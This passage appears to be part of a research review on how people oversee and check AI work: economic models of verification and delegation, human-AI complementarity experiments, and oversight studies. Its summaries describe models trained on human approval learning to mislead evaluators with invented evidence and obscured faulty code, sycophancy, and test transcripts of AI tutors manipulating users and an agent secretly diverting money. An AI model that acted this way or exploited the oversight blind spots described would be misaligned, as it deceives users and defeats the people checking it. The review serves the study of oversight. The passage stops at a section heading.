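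An unchecked task isn't necessarily a harmful one either. In the model, the damage is

(1 − τ) · (1 − *s*) · *L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* the share of it that people verify and τ how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. If τ is 1, unchecked work does no damage at all. Catalini and colleagues assume that τ declines as the measurability gap widens, unless people spend enough time correcting the AI. There is no separate term for ordinary mistakes by an AI that is trying to do what people want, so an AI that makes fewer of them doesn't reduce the damage unless one counts that as better alignment.

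Nobody has fitted the model to data, so the percentages only illustrate how it works. Its main prediction, that the gap will widen, follows almost directly from letting *K* grow without bound while human time limits *S*. Feedback could also become faster, and in the original example, halving every feedback latency would eliminate the unchecked share even at a *K* of 0.9. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, expect AI to make consultants' work harder for clients to judge at first, but think AI agents may later make the results easier to measure.

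### A worker who decides whether to check

A firm may have the money for checking and still not get it, because the decision often rests with the worker. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Let pA be the AI's probability of success, pW hers, and φ her detection rate. When she hands over every task, the probability of success is

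pA + (1 − pA) · φ · pW.

The AI gets the task right, or it fails, she notices, and she then succeeds herself.

Suppose the AI is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. If she hands over the work without checking it, success falls by 10 percentage points. If she caught every AI error and redid that work herself, she would add 0.35 × 0.75, or about 26 points, to the AI's 65 percent. She therefore has to catch about 38 percent of the AI's errors to do as well as she would alone.

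If she catches half of the errors, checking adds 13 points. For a weaker worker who also catches half but succeeds only 30 percent of the time, checking adds only 5 points, because she usually fails to repair the errors she finds. Checking therefore adds least where people are weakest, even if claim 2 is false and they detect errors as well as anyone. If claim 2 is true, the difference is larger. If each worker's detection rate equals her success rate, as for the pathologist reading slides, checking adds about 20 points for the stronger worker and about 3 for the weaker one.

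The weaker worker still benefits far more from having the AI. Her success rate rises from 30 percent to 65 percent without checking and to 70 percent with it. Her checks would also add 13 points, rather than 5, if she could pass the errors she finds to the stronger worker. An organisation that looked only at how much checking improved her own results might conclude that she was bad at finding errors, when her difficulty was in fixing them.

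Huang and colleagues leave out false alarms, so the worker in their model never disputes a correct answer. False alarms would make checking less useful. If workers redid the task each time they disputed an answer, checking would stop helping the stronger worker once she disputed about 81 percent of the AI's correct answers. For the weaker worker, the threshold would be about 12 percent.

#### Sudden switches

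The worker also cares about effort. In the main example, her payoff is 8 for a success and −6 for a failure, a difference of 14. Handing over a task unchecked lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces her expected payoff by 1.4. She therefore does the task herself if the effort would reduce her payoff by 1.3, but hands it over if the effort would reduce it by 1.5.

The worker hands over either all of these tasks or none, because each one she hands over changes her payoff by the same amount. A small change in her abilities can therefore change her whole way of working. Whether she then checks for errors depends on how good she is at catching them. A worker who would catch only 17 percent of errors at full effort doesn't check at all, because fixing those errors isn't worth the effort to her.

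Her employer has more at stake. In the example, being right instead of wrong is worth 26 to the employer, so it loses 2.6 per task from the switch and recovers less than 0.5 from the effort she saves. She has made the best choice for herself, without misjudging the AI or becoming complacent. Her employer can't prevent this by telling her how accurate the AI is, because she already knows.

A better AI can make the outcome worse. Suppose the task takes the same worker effort worth 1. When the AI is 65 percent accurate, she does the task herself, because unchecked delegation would lose her 1.4. If the AI improves to 70 percent, delegation would lose her only 0.7, so she delegates the task without checking the result. Success falls from 75 to 70 percent. This can happen only while the AI is accurate enough for her to delegate but still less accurate than she is.

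Training a worker to check better can make results worse. For example, a worker who could catch 33 percent of errors at full effort, and for whom the task takes effort worth 1.25, does the task herself and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If training raises the share she could catch to 34 percent, checked delegation becomes slightly more attractive. She then delegates everything and checks with a little more than half of her full effort, which catches about 23 percent of errors. Her success rate falls to 71 percent, even though a manager would see a better-trained worker who checks every output.

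These jumps are sharp partly because of how costs are defined in the model. When Huang and colleagues added a small cost that grows with the share of work delegated, the worker moved gradually from doing everything to delegating everything. The change would also be smoother across a large organisation, since its workers would reach their thresholds at different times. The conflict of interest remains in both cases.

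Huang and colleagues also use chest X-ray data to show how to estimate the quantities in their model. They count a reading as correct only if it matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. Under their model, these results imply a detection rate of 9 percent. But that estimate depends on a single extra correct case, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

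### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employer could try to solve this problem by paying for good results. But Knowledge at Wharton describes a "human-AI contracting paradox", found by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which the rarer the AI's errors are, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

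A simple case shows why. Suppose the AI makes an error in a fraction *p* of its outputs, and a careful check catches a fraction *q* of those errors at a cost of *c* in effort. The employer can't see whether the reviewer has checked, so it pays her a bonus *b* whenever the final output is right. Checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by *p* × *q*, so it is worth her while only if

*b* ≥ *c*/(*p* × *q*).

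Suppose a check takes effort that she values at $1 and catches 80 percent of errors. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile for her. The minimum rises to $125 at an error rate of 1 percent and $1,250 at 0.1 percent. She receives the bonus for almost every output, because almost every output is right whether or not she checks it.

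Most of that bonus is pure gain for her. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar free-riding effect in investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to motivate her.

The employer may then give up on checking even when it would be well worth the effort. Suppose an unseen error costs the firm $10,000. At an error rate of 1.3 percent, checking prevents an average loss of $104 per output and the bonus costs about $96, so the firm pays it. At 1.2 percent, checking prevents a loss of $96 but the bonus costs about $104, so the firm stops checking. Unseen errors then rise from 2.6 to 12 per 1,000 outputs, even though the AI is slightly better. The firm might reasonably prefer the less reliable AI, which is one of the responses Knowledge at Wharton lists.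 The others are to delay adopting better AI, or to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures.

If further improvement brought the AI's error rate below 0.26 percent, fewer errors would go unseen than before the firm stopped checking.

Fines would be cheaper than bonuses in theory. If the AI's error rate was 1 percent and the reviewer lost $125 for each error she missed, a careful reviewer would pay only 25 cents per output on average, and her employer could easily compensate her for that. But few people would accept fines that grew to thousands of dollars as the AI improved. Bonuses and fines based on accuracy also require the employer to find out whether the output was right. If the output is a business plan that takes ten years to succeed or fail, the reviewer may have left long before anyone knows.

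The cost of checking also depends on whether people know where errors are likely to be. According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others than with one that is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose an AI makes one error in 100 outputs. If the reviewer has no idea where it is, the employer has to offer a bonus of $125 on each output, or about $12,500 in all. If she knows that it is among a particular ten, the error rate in that group is 10 percent, and bonuses of $12.50 on those ten cost about $125. Complement training could therefore make checking cheaper if it concentrated the AI's errors on tasks that people recognised as its weak points.

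## Experiments on people working with AI

In experiments, people and AI working together do not, on average, reach complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

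When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. When people created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better by 0.19. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts a person can leave to the AI, while in most of the decision experiments both partners made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

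Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Pairs outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Part of this difference arises because the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. A person who ignored the AI completely would still match the better partner if she was the stronger one, but would fall short if the AI was stronger.

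Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone (% right) | AI alone (% right) | Together (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

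The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong and the human-AI pairs got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors, or 63 percent. With hotel reviews, people changed the AI's answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, for a net loss of 4 correct answers in every 100. This fits claim 2, that people who do a task badly also check it badly. But it is weak evidence about how well people detect errors, because they may have noticed many of the AI's errors on fake reviews and also overruled even more of its right answers.

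### What newer reviews add

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Generative AI has therefore not changed the basic pattern, though the second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Peer review also takes time, so many of the models were probably well behind those in use by late 2026.

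The update changes some details. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over the person working alone. Giving the person and the AI different subtasks was associated with better results relative to both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because they made many comparisons and the experiments also differed in other ways.

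*AI and jobs*, another review, by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that in randomised trials the ambiguity of a task mattered more than its complexity. AI gave the most consistent gains on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones depended on whether people worked its output into their own thinking or passively relied on it. This is a difficulty for oversight, because on ambiguous tasks a checker also has no clear standard for judging the output.

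### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

All these averages measure only how good the final answers were. Finding out how people use an AI's advice requires comparing their judgements with and without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Their experiment showed that radiologists double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI.

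The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. One group read every X-ray under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers treated the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

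The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure.

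Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. In the version that fitted best,

log odds with AI = 0.88 × (log odds from own reading) + 0.26 × (AI evidence).

Someone who used the information perfectly would have a weight of 1 on both terms. With a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. But giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why people did worse with it, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement.

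The harm came from correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own evidence. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30 percent. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow on the X-ray may already put the chance at 60 percent. If the AI examined the same shadow and reached only 30 percent, she should probably lower her estimate. If she counts the AI's figure as new evidence, she raises her estimate instead. In 22.5 percent of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would adjust her estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI made radiologists less accurate on those readings.

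The researchers then used the AI's probability to decide whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's output. The best policy rarely chose the third option. The AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. For one common finding, the best policy gave the AI nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If that cost was high enough, radiologists took part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer.

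This is a strong argument for routing over assistance, at least for yes-or-no judgements and an AI that outputs a probability. But routing also creates a blind spot in oversight by design, because nobody checks the cases that go to the AI alone. The calculation is based on the errors the AI made on these 324 patients. If a hospital bought a new scanner and the AI became confidently wrong about its images, no radiologist would see those cases.

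Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to examine which radiologists gained from AI. Across 15 conditions, average accuracy rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others who were equally well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy equally closely, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others who were equally accurate. These are correlations, and the one with calibration loses statistical significance in several of Martin's checks. They suggest that weak readers can benefit from AI if they know how weak they are, but not that those readers catch the AI's errors, because someone who copies a better AI becomes more accurate while also copying its mistakes.

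### Consultants who could have found the answer

Whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, people in the best-known experiment with knowledge workers relied on it too much, on a task that most of them could do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment, in which 758 members of Boston Consulting Group took part in 2023. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), and some had GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it.

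About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a shoe, a task that pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12 percent more of the 18 subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced answers that graders rated around 30 percent higher. The weaker consultants gained the most.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

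| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so about 84% of the consultants with AI could presumably have solved the case without it. Therefore, at least 14% of those with GPT-4, and at least 24% of those who had also taken the course, could have found the right answer but gave a wrong one, so blind spots can evidently appear on work that people do well.

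The AI also made the wrong answers look better. Graders who did not know the solution rated wrong recommendations at about 5.3 when they were written without AI and around 7 when they were written with it. Right recommendations written without AI scored only about 6, so a senior partner who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have preferred the AI-assisted mistakes.

The experiment is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and later models may well solve the case. It also used a single task, chosen because the AI failed at it, so it can't show how often such failures happen. The danger remains wherever an AI fails at a task that looks like ones it does well. Several of the same researchers have since published *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment on generative AI and teamwork. Vaccaro and colleagues cite it when they call for research on how to divide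 subtasks between people and AI.

### Models that learn to convince

GPT-4's polish could have been a by-product of writing well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers took two small language models trained by imitation, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using a proxy for human approval as the reward.

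For the reading questions, they tried two rewards, one from a model that predicted people's judgements on this same task and one from a model of general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, whose passage was too long to read in that time, and ten minutes for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The detection rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and an evaluator who was unsure counts as having noticed the error.

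| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Detection rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The models had learned to invent more plausible evidence when answering reading questions and to avoid contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators tended to test them instead of following the logic. Those programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen the tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

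This is one of the few direct comparisons between an imitation-trained model and the same model after another kind of training. It is evidence against training on approval, but it applies to complement training only when developers use user satisfaction to score what the person and the AI produce together.

The pressure to mislead is greatest where approval is a weak sign that an answer is correct. Suppose evaluators approve 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. A model that replaces a wrong answer with a right one gains 85 points of approval on average. If it only makes the wrong answer more persuasive, so that 30 percent of evaluators approve it, it gains 20. But if evaluators already approve 60 percent of wrong answers, correcting one gains only 35 points, and a 20-point gain from persuasion is more than half of that. Models may also learn to persuade much more easily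 than they learn to answer hard questions correctly. So if developers moved AI towards work that people can't check and then tuned it on approval, the tuning would do the most damage where people were already poor at detecting errors.

The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and only ten students judged the programs. All the evaluators were fairly skilled, so the results can't show whether less skilled ones would have been misled more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports the general mechanism but doesn't repeat the experiment. It explains how flaws in human feedback can lead a model to agree with users even when that makes it less accurate, and finds that the size of this bias in the reward predicts which way the model's behaviour drifts.

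### Skill, effort and trust

People can miss an AI's error for at least three reasons. They may lack the skill to recognise it, or have the skill but not make the effort. They may also notice that something is wrong but accept the AI's answer anyway because they trust it too much. Only lack of skill makes errors harder to catch on the tasks people do badly. If the cause is too little effort or too much trust, training AI to complement humans has no special tendency to create blind spots, and better incentives or information might remove any that exist.

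An experiment can separate these causes if the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong and vary what people see and earn. Suppose they choose 100 cases that the AI gets wrong and give them to four similar groups:

| What the group does | Cases it gets right (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Judges alone, with a bonus for accuracy | 70 |
| Judges alone, with no bonus | 60 |
| Judges alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision | 45 |
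| Sees the AI's answer from the start | 35 |

In this invented example, 30 errors are beyond people's skill, at least at the level of effort the bonus produces. Another 10 go unnoticed because people without a bonus try less hard. People miss 15 more because they wrongly trust the AI and give up their own correct answers. The last 10 are harder to classify. People who see the AI's answer first may not make the effort to form their own view, and they may skip that effort because they trust the AI. To separate low effort from trust, the researchers would also have to vary the bonus, or what people know about the AI's reliability, within the group that sees the AI's answer first.

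*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven studies, all similar to those in the third group. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. This design shows when clinicians abandon a correct answer, but it requires them to make their own diagnosis first, so it probably understates how much people miss when they can skip that step.

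Agarwal and colleagues tested whether lack of effort explained their results by offering some radiologists, chosen at random, the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference, and radiologists took about 4 percent longer with the AI than without it. Lack of effort therefore seems a poor explanation, though a larger bonus might have had more effect. The radiologists' main problem was how they combined their own reading with the AI's. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring says they gave the AI little weight almost entirely because they neglected the information it provided, whereas fact-checkers in a related experiment mostly overrated their own information. Both groups trusted the AI too little, which leads people to reject its correct answers more often than to accept its wrong ones.

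In the Wen experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the approval-trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. Their skill hadn't changed either, but the wrong answers looked more convincing to people with that skill and that much time. An evaluator with an afternoon for each program might have caught many more of the errors. If so, the constraint was time, as it was for the lawyer with the enormous contract.

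Lack of skill doesn't explain many of the consultants' wrong answers, but the results don't show whether low effort or trust in the AI does. People with AI spent less time on the case, and a person who believes an answer has good reason to stop checking it. The course may have made this worse by making them more comfortable with the tool. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to AI as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. The consultants were good at the case but seem to have lacked that skill.

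Records from ordinary work are even harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Finding out which would require checking how many of the clots they accepted were real.

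## Experiments on overseeing AI output

Researchers can tell deserved trust from carelessness when they already know which of the AI's answers are right. Three linked studies apply this approach to oversight. People and an AI separately judge the same material, such as a chatbot's factual claims or a transcript of an AI agent at work, and the researchers compare both verdicts with a reference answer. The AI's errors in these studies are therefore wrong verdicts, and if both the AI and the person accept a false claim, the mistake goes undetected.

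Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies. Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit devoted to complementarity, which they announced in Sampura Research's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*. Their mostly disappointing results are more convincing because they have good reason to hope that complementarity works.

### Sending doubtful facts to people

Jain and colleagues started with fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters established which sentences were accurate. The AI judge was a Gemini model that the researchers had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking, a form of imitation training. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50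 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. People recruited online, who could do their own research, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. The routing rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority's. On the 280 sentences routed to people, the majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. This 10.8-point improvement on 14.6 percent of the sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent.

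That is complementarity, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflated it slightly.

The AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged, and the other 125 were among sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident. The routing rule therefore created a blind spot that contained more than half of the AI's errors. Sending those sentences to people instead would have produced more errors, because the majority verdict among people was wrong on about 18 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the AI. People could have helped there only by checking the AI's verdicts without replacing them all, which assistance is meant to make possible.

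### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on sentences where the AI had low confidence, each with a separate group of raters. Some groups saw only what the AI had found on the web, while others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | All sentences (% right) | AI right (% right) | AI wrong (% right) |
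|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's 60.5 percent accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's whole argument were the most accurate when the AI was right and the least accurate when it was wrong. Search results and quotations made raters more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong, so this was the only kind of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy.

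Jain and colleagues may have made wrong arguments more harmful by how they chose which argument to display. Among the runs that reached the most common verdict, they showed the argument that a model of human preferences scored highest. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, and picking the most approved of many answers could have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

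The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay to test whether more effort would help. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from about 61 to 67 percent, a difference that was barely statistically significant. With or without the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on those sentences than unassisted raters. So carelessness may explain some missed errors, but not most of the loss of accuracy from seeing the verdict.

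Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This simple form of debate did not lead people to rely too much on the AI, but it did not help them either. Their accuracy was 64.9 percent. The display had twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better result for debate, in which human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. But its baseline is the judges' own beliefs before the debate, whereas Jain's unassisted raters could look each sentence up. Debate may well improve on a person's first guess and still be no better than a web search.

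#### The effect of practice

In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings from people assisted by search results and quotations to take a majority vote. Routing doubtful sentences to this group raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, two points higher than routing them to unassisted people. Some of the gain could have come from practice, because the follow-up was open to people from the earlier rounds, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round.

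A later round suggests that much of it did. By then the raters had more experience, and their individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Routing achieved 90.3 percent accuracy with unassisted people and 90.5 percent with people who saw search results and quotations. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, and an organisation that tested it only once would miss the change.

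### Why low confidence is a poor guide

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine sources. These included graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, web research, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. More than 400 people took part, and the AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3 percent of it. They set the routing rules on part of the remaining data and tested them on the other 952 items:

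| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people right | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) |
| Majority of people wrong | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

The AI was right on 68.9 percent of items and people on 49.9 percent. Someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would have reached 77.8 percent. The best rule for routing items between the AI and people reached 69.3 percent, or about four more correct items than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

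People were right on 59 percent of the items the AI got right, but on only 29 percent of those it got wrong. This limits how much any routing rule can help by sending items to people. But the rule also fell short of that limit, sending people only 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong.

This is because the AI was more confident on those 85 items, averaging 0.65, than on the items that both got wrong, where it averaged 0.52. A rule that sends people the AI's least confident answers therefore tends to pick items that people can't answer either, and misses many of the errors they could correct. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5 percent.

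On the deception transcripts, the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not help identify errors. These transcripts made up 19 percent of the test items but 28 of the 85 that only people got right. In one set, an AI tutor had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. People noticed when the tutor tried to coax information out of the user, while the AI was better at spotting dangerous links and code. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people's experience of being manipulated by other people is useful for overseeing AI.

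#### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on items where the AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items of this kind, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent.

About two-thirds of that gain came from the 46 items that the AI got right, on which people improved from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On the other 76, they went from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could easily be chance. Even when the AI was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61 percent of the time. Unlike the full argument in the fact-checking study, the help did not make people less accurate on those items, but their accuracy was already so low that it had much less room to fall.

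#### When the question disappears

The other kind of assistance was subtask delegation, in which GPT-5-mini divided each question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high, left the rest to a person, and combined the answers. This worked well for some tasks. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, apparently because the smaller questions directed attention to the relevant passages.

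The combined answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts in this test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided that task into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself.

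These failures are weak evidence about whether people can recognise deception, because without help the majority had been right on all four low-confidence transcripts from one source and on four of the seven from another. The assistance created a blind spot by replacing a question that people could often answer with irrelevant ones.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements about 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items are closer to the work of overseeing AI. People decided, for instance, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers compared their most common answer with the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

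The study defines two quantities for measuring what people can add. Let *H* be 1 when the people are right and 0 when they are wrong, and let *A* be the same for the AI. Then

opportunity = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0)

risk = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1).

Opportunity is the share of all items on which switching from the AI's answer to the people's would correct an error, and risk is the share on which it would introduce one. A perfect chooser, who always picks a right answer if there is one, has an accuracy equal to the AI's, Pr(*A* = 1), plus the opportunity. The chooser's gain over the AI or people, whichever is more accurate, equals the opportunity if that is the AI and the risk if it is people.

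Without assistance, people were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. Only people were right on 12.7 percent (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent (the risk), so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would have been right on 78.0 percent. This left much more room for improvement than in Xu's study, partly because people and the AI were closer in accuracy.

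Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of items, and people were right on 36.7 percent of those. To find the matching figure for the items Sonnet got right, subtract the risk from Sonnet's accuracy and divide by that accuracy:

(65.3 − 15.5)/65.3 = 76 percent.

People were about half as likely to be right when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If human and AI errors had coincided only by chance, people would have been right 62.5 percent of the time in both cases and would have corrected about 22 AI errors in every 100 items. They corrected about 13.

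The study used Sonnet and Gemini, general-purpose models that were not trained to complement people and already tend to fail on the same cases as people. If reviewers missed 63 percent of the errors made by a model trained to complement people, that would be no worse than the result here. None of the three studies includes the comparison that would isolate the effect of such training.

Some of the measured overlap may also come from flaws in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, a person and an AI who both answer correctly will appear to share an error. The researchers found one transcript labelled as innocent in which the agent did leak data, as the AI judge had reported. For the items about preferred replies, the reference answer is the original user's choice, but raters could not see the earlier conversation that may have influenced it.

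#### People compared with a second AI

Replacing human review with a second model could save an organisation effort, but in this study it would have provided less independent information. Errors by Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either source gave it would have been right on 74.9 percent of test items with the two models, and on 78 to 79 percent with people and either model.

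People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On every dataset, they were right about some items that both models got wrong. Replacing human reviewers with a marginally more accurate AI could therefore leave more errors uncaught. A second model that differs more from Sonnet might do better, but the study tested only this pair.

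### How assistance reduced corrections

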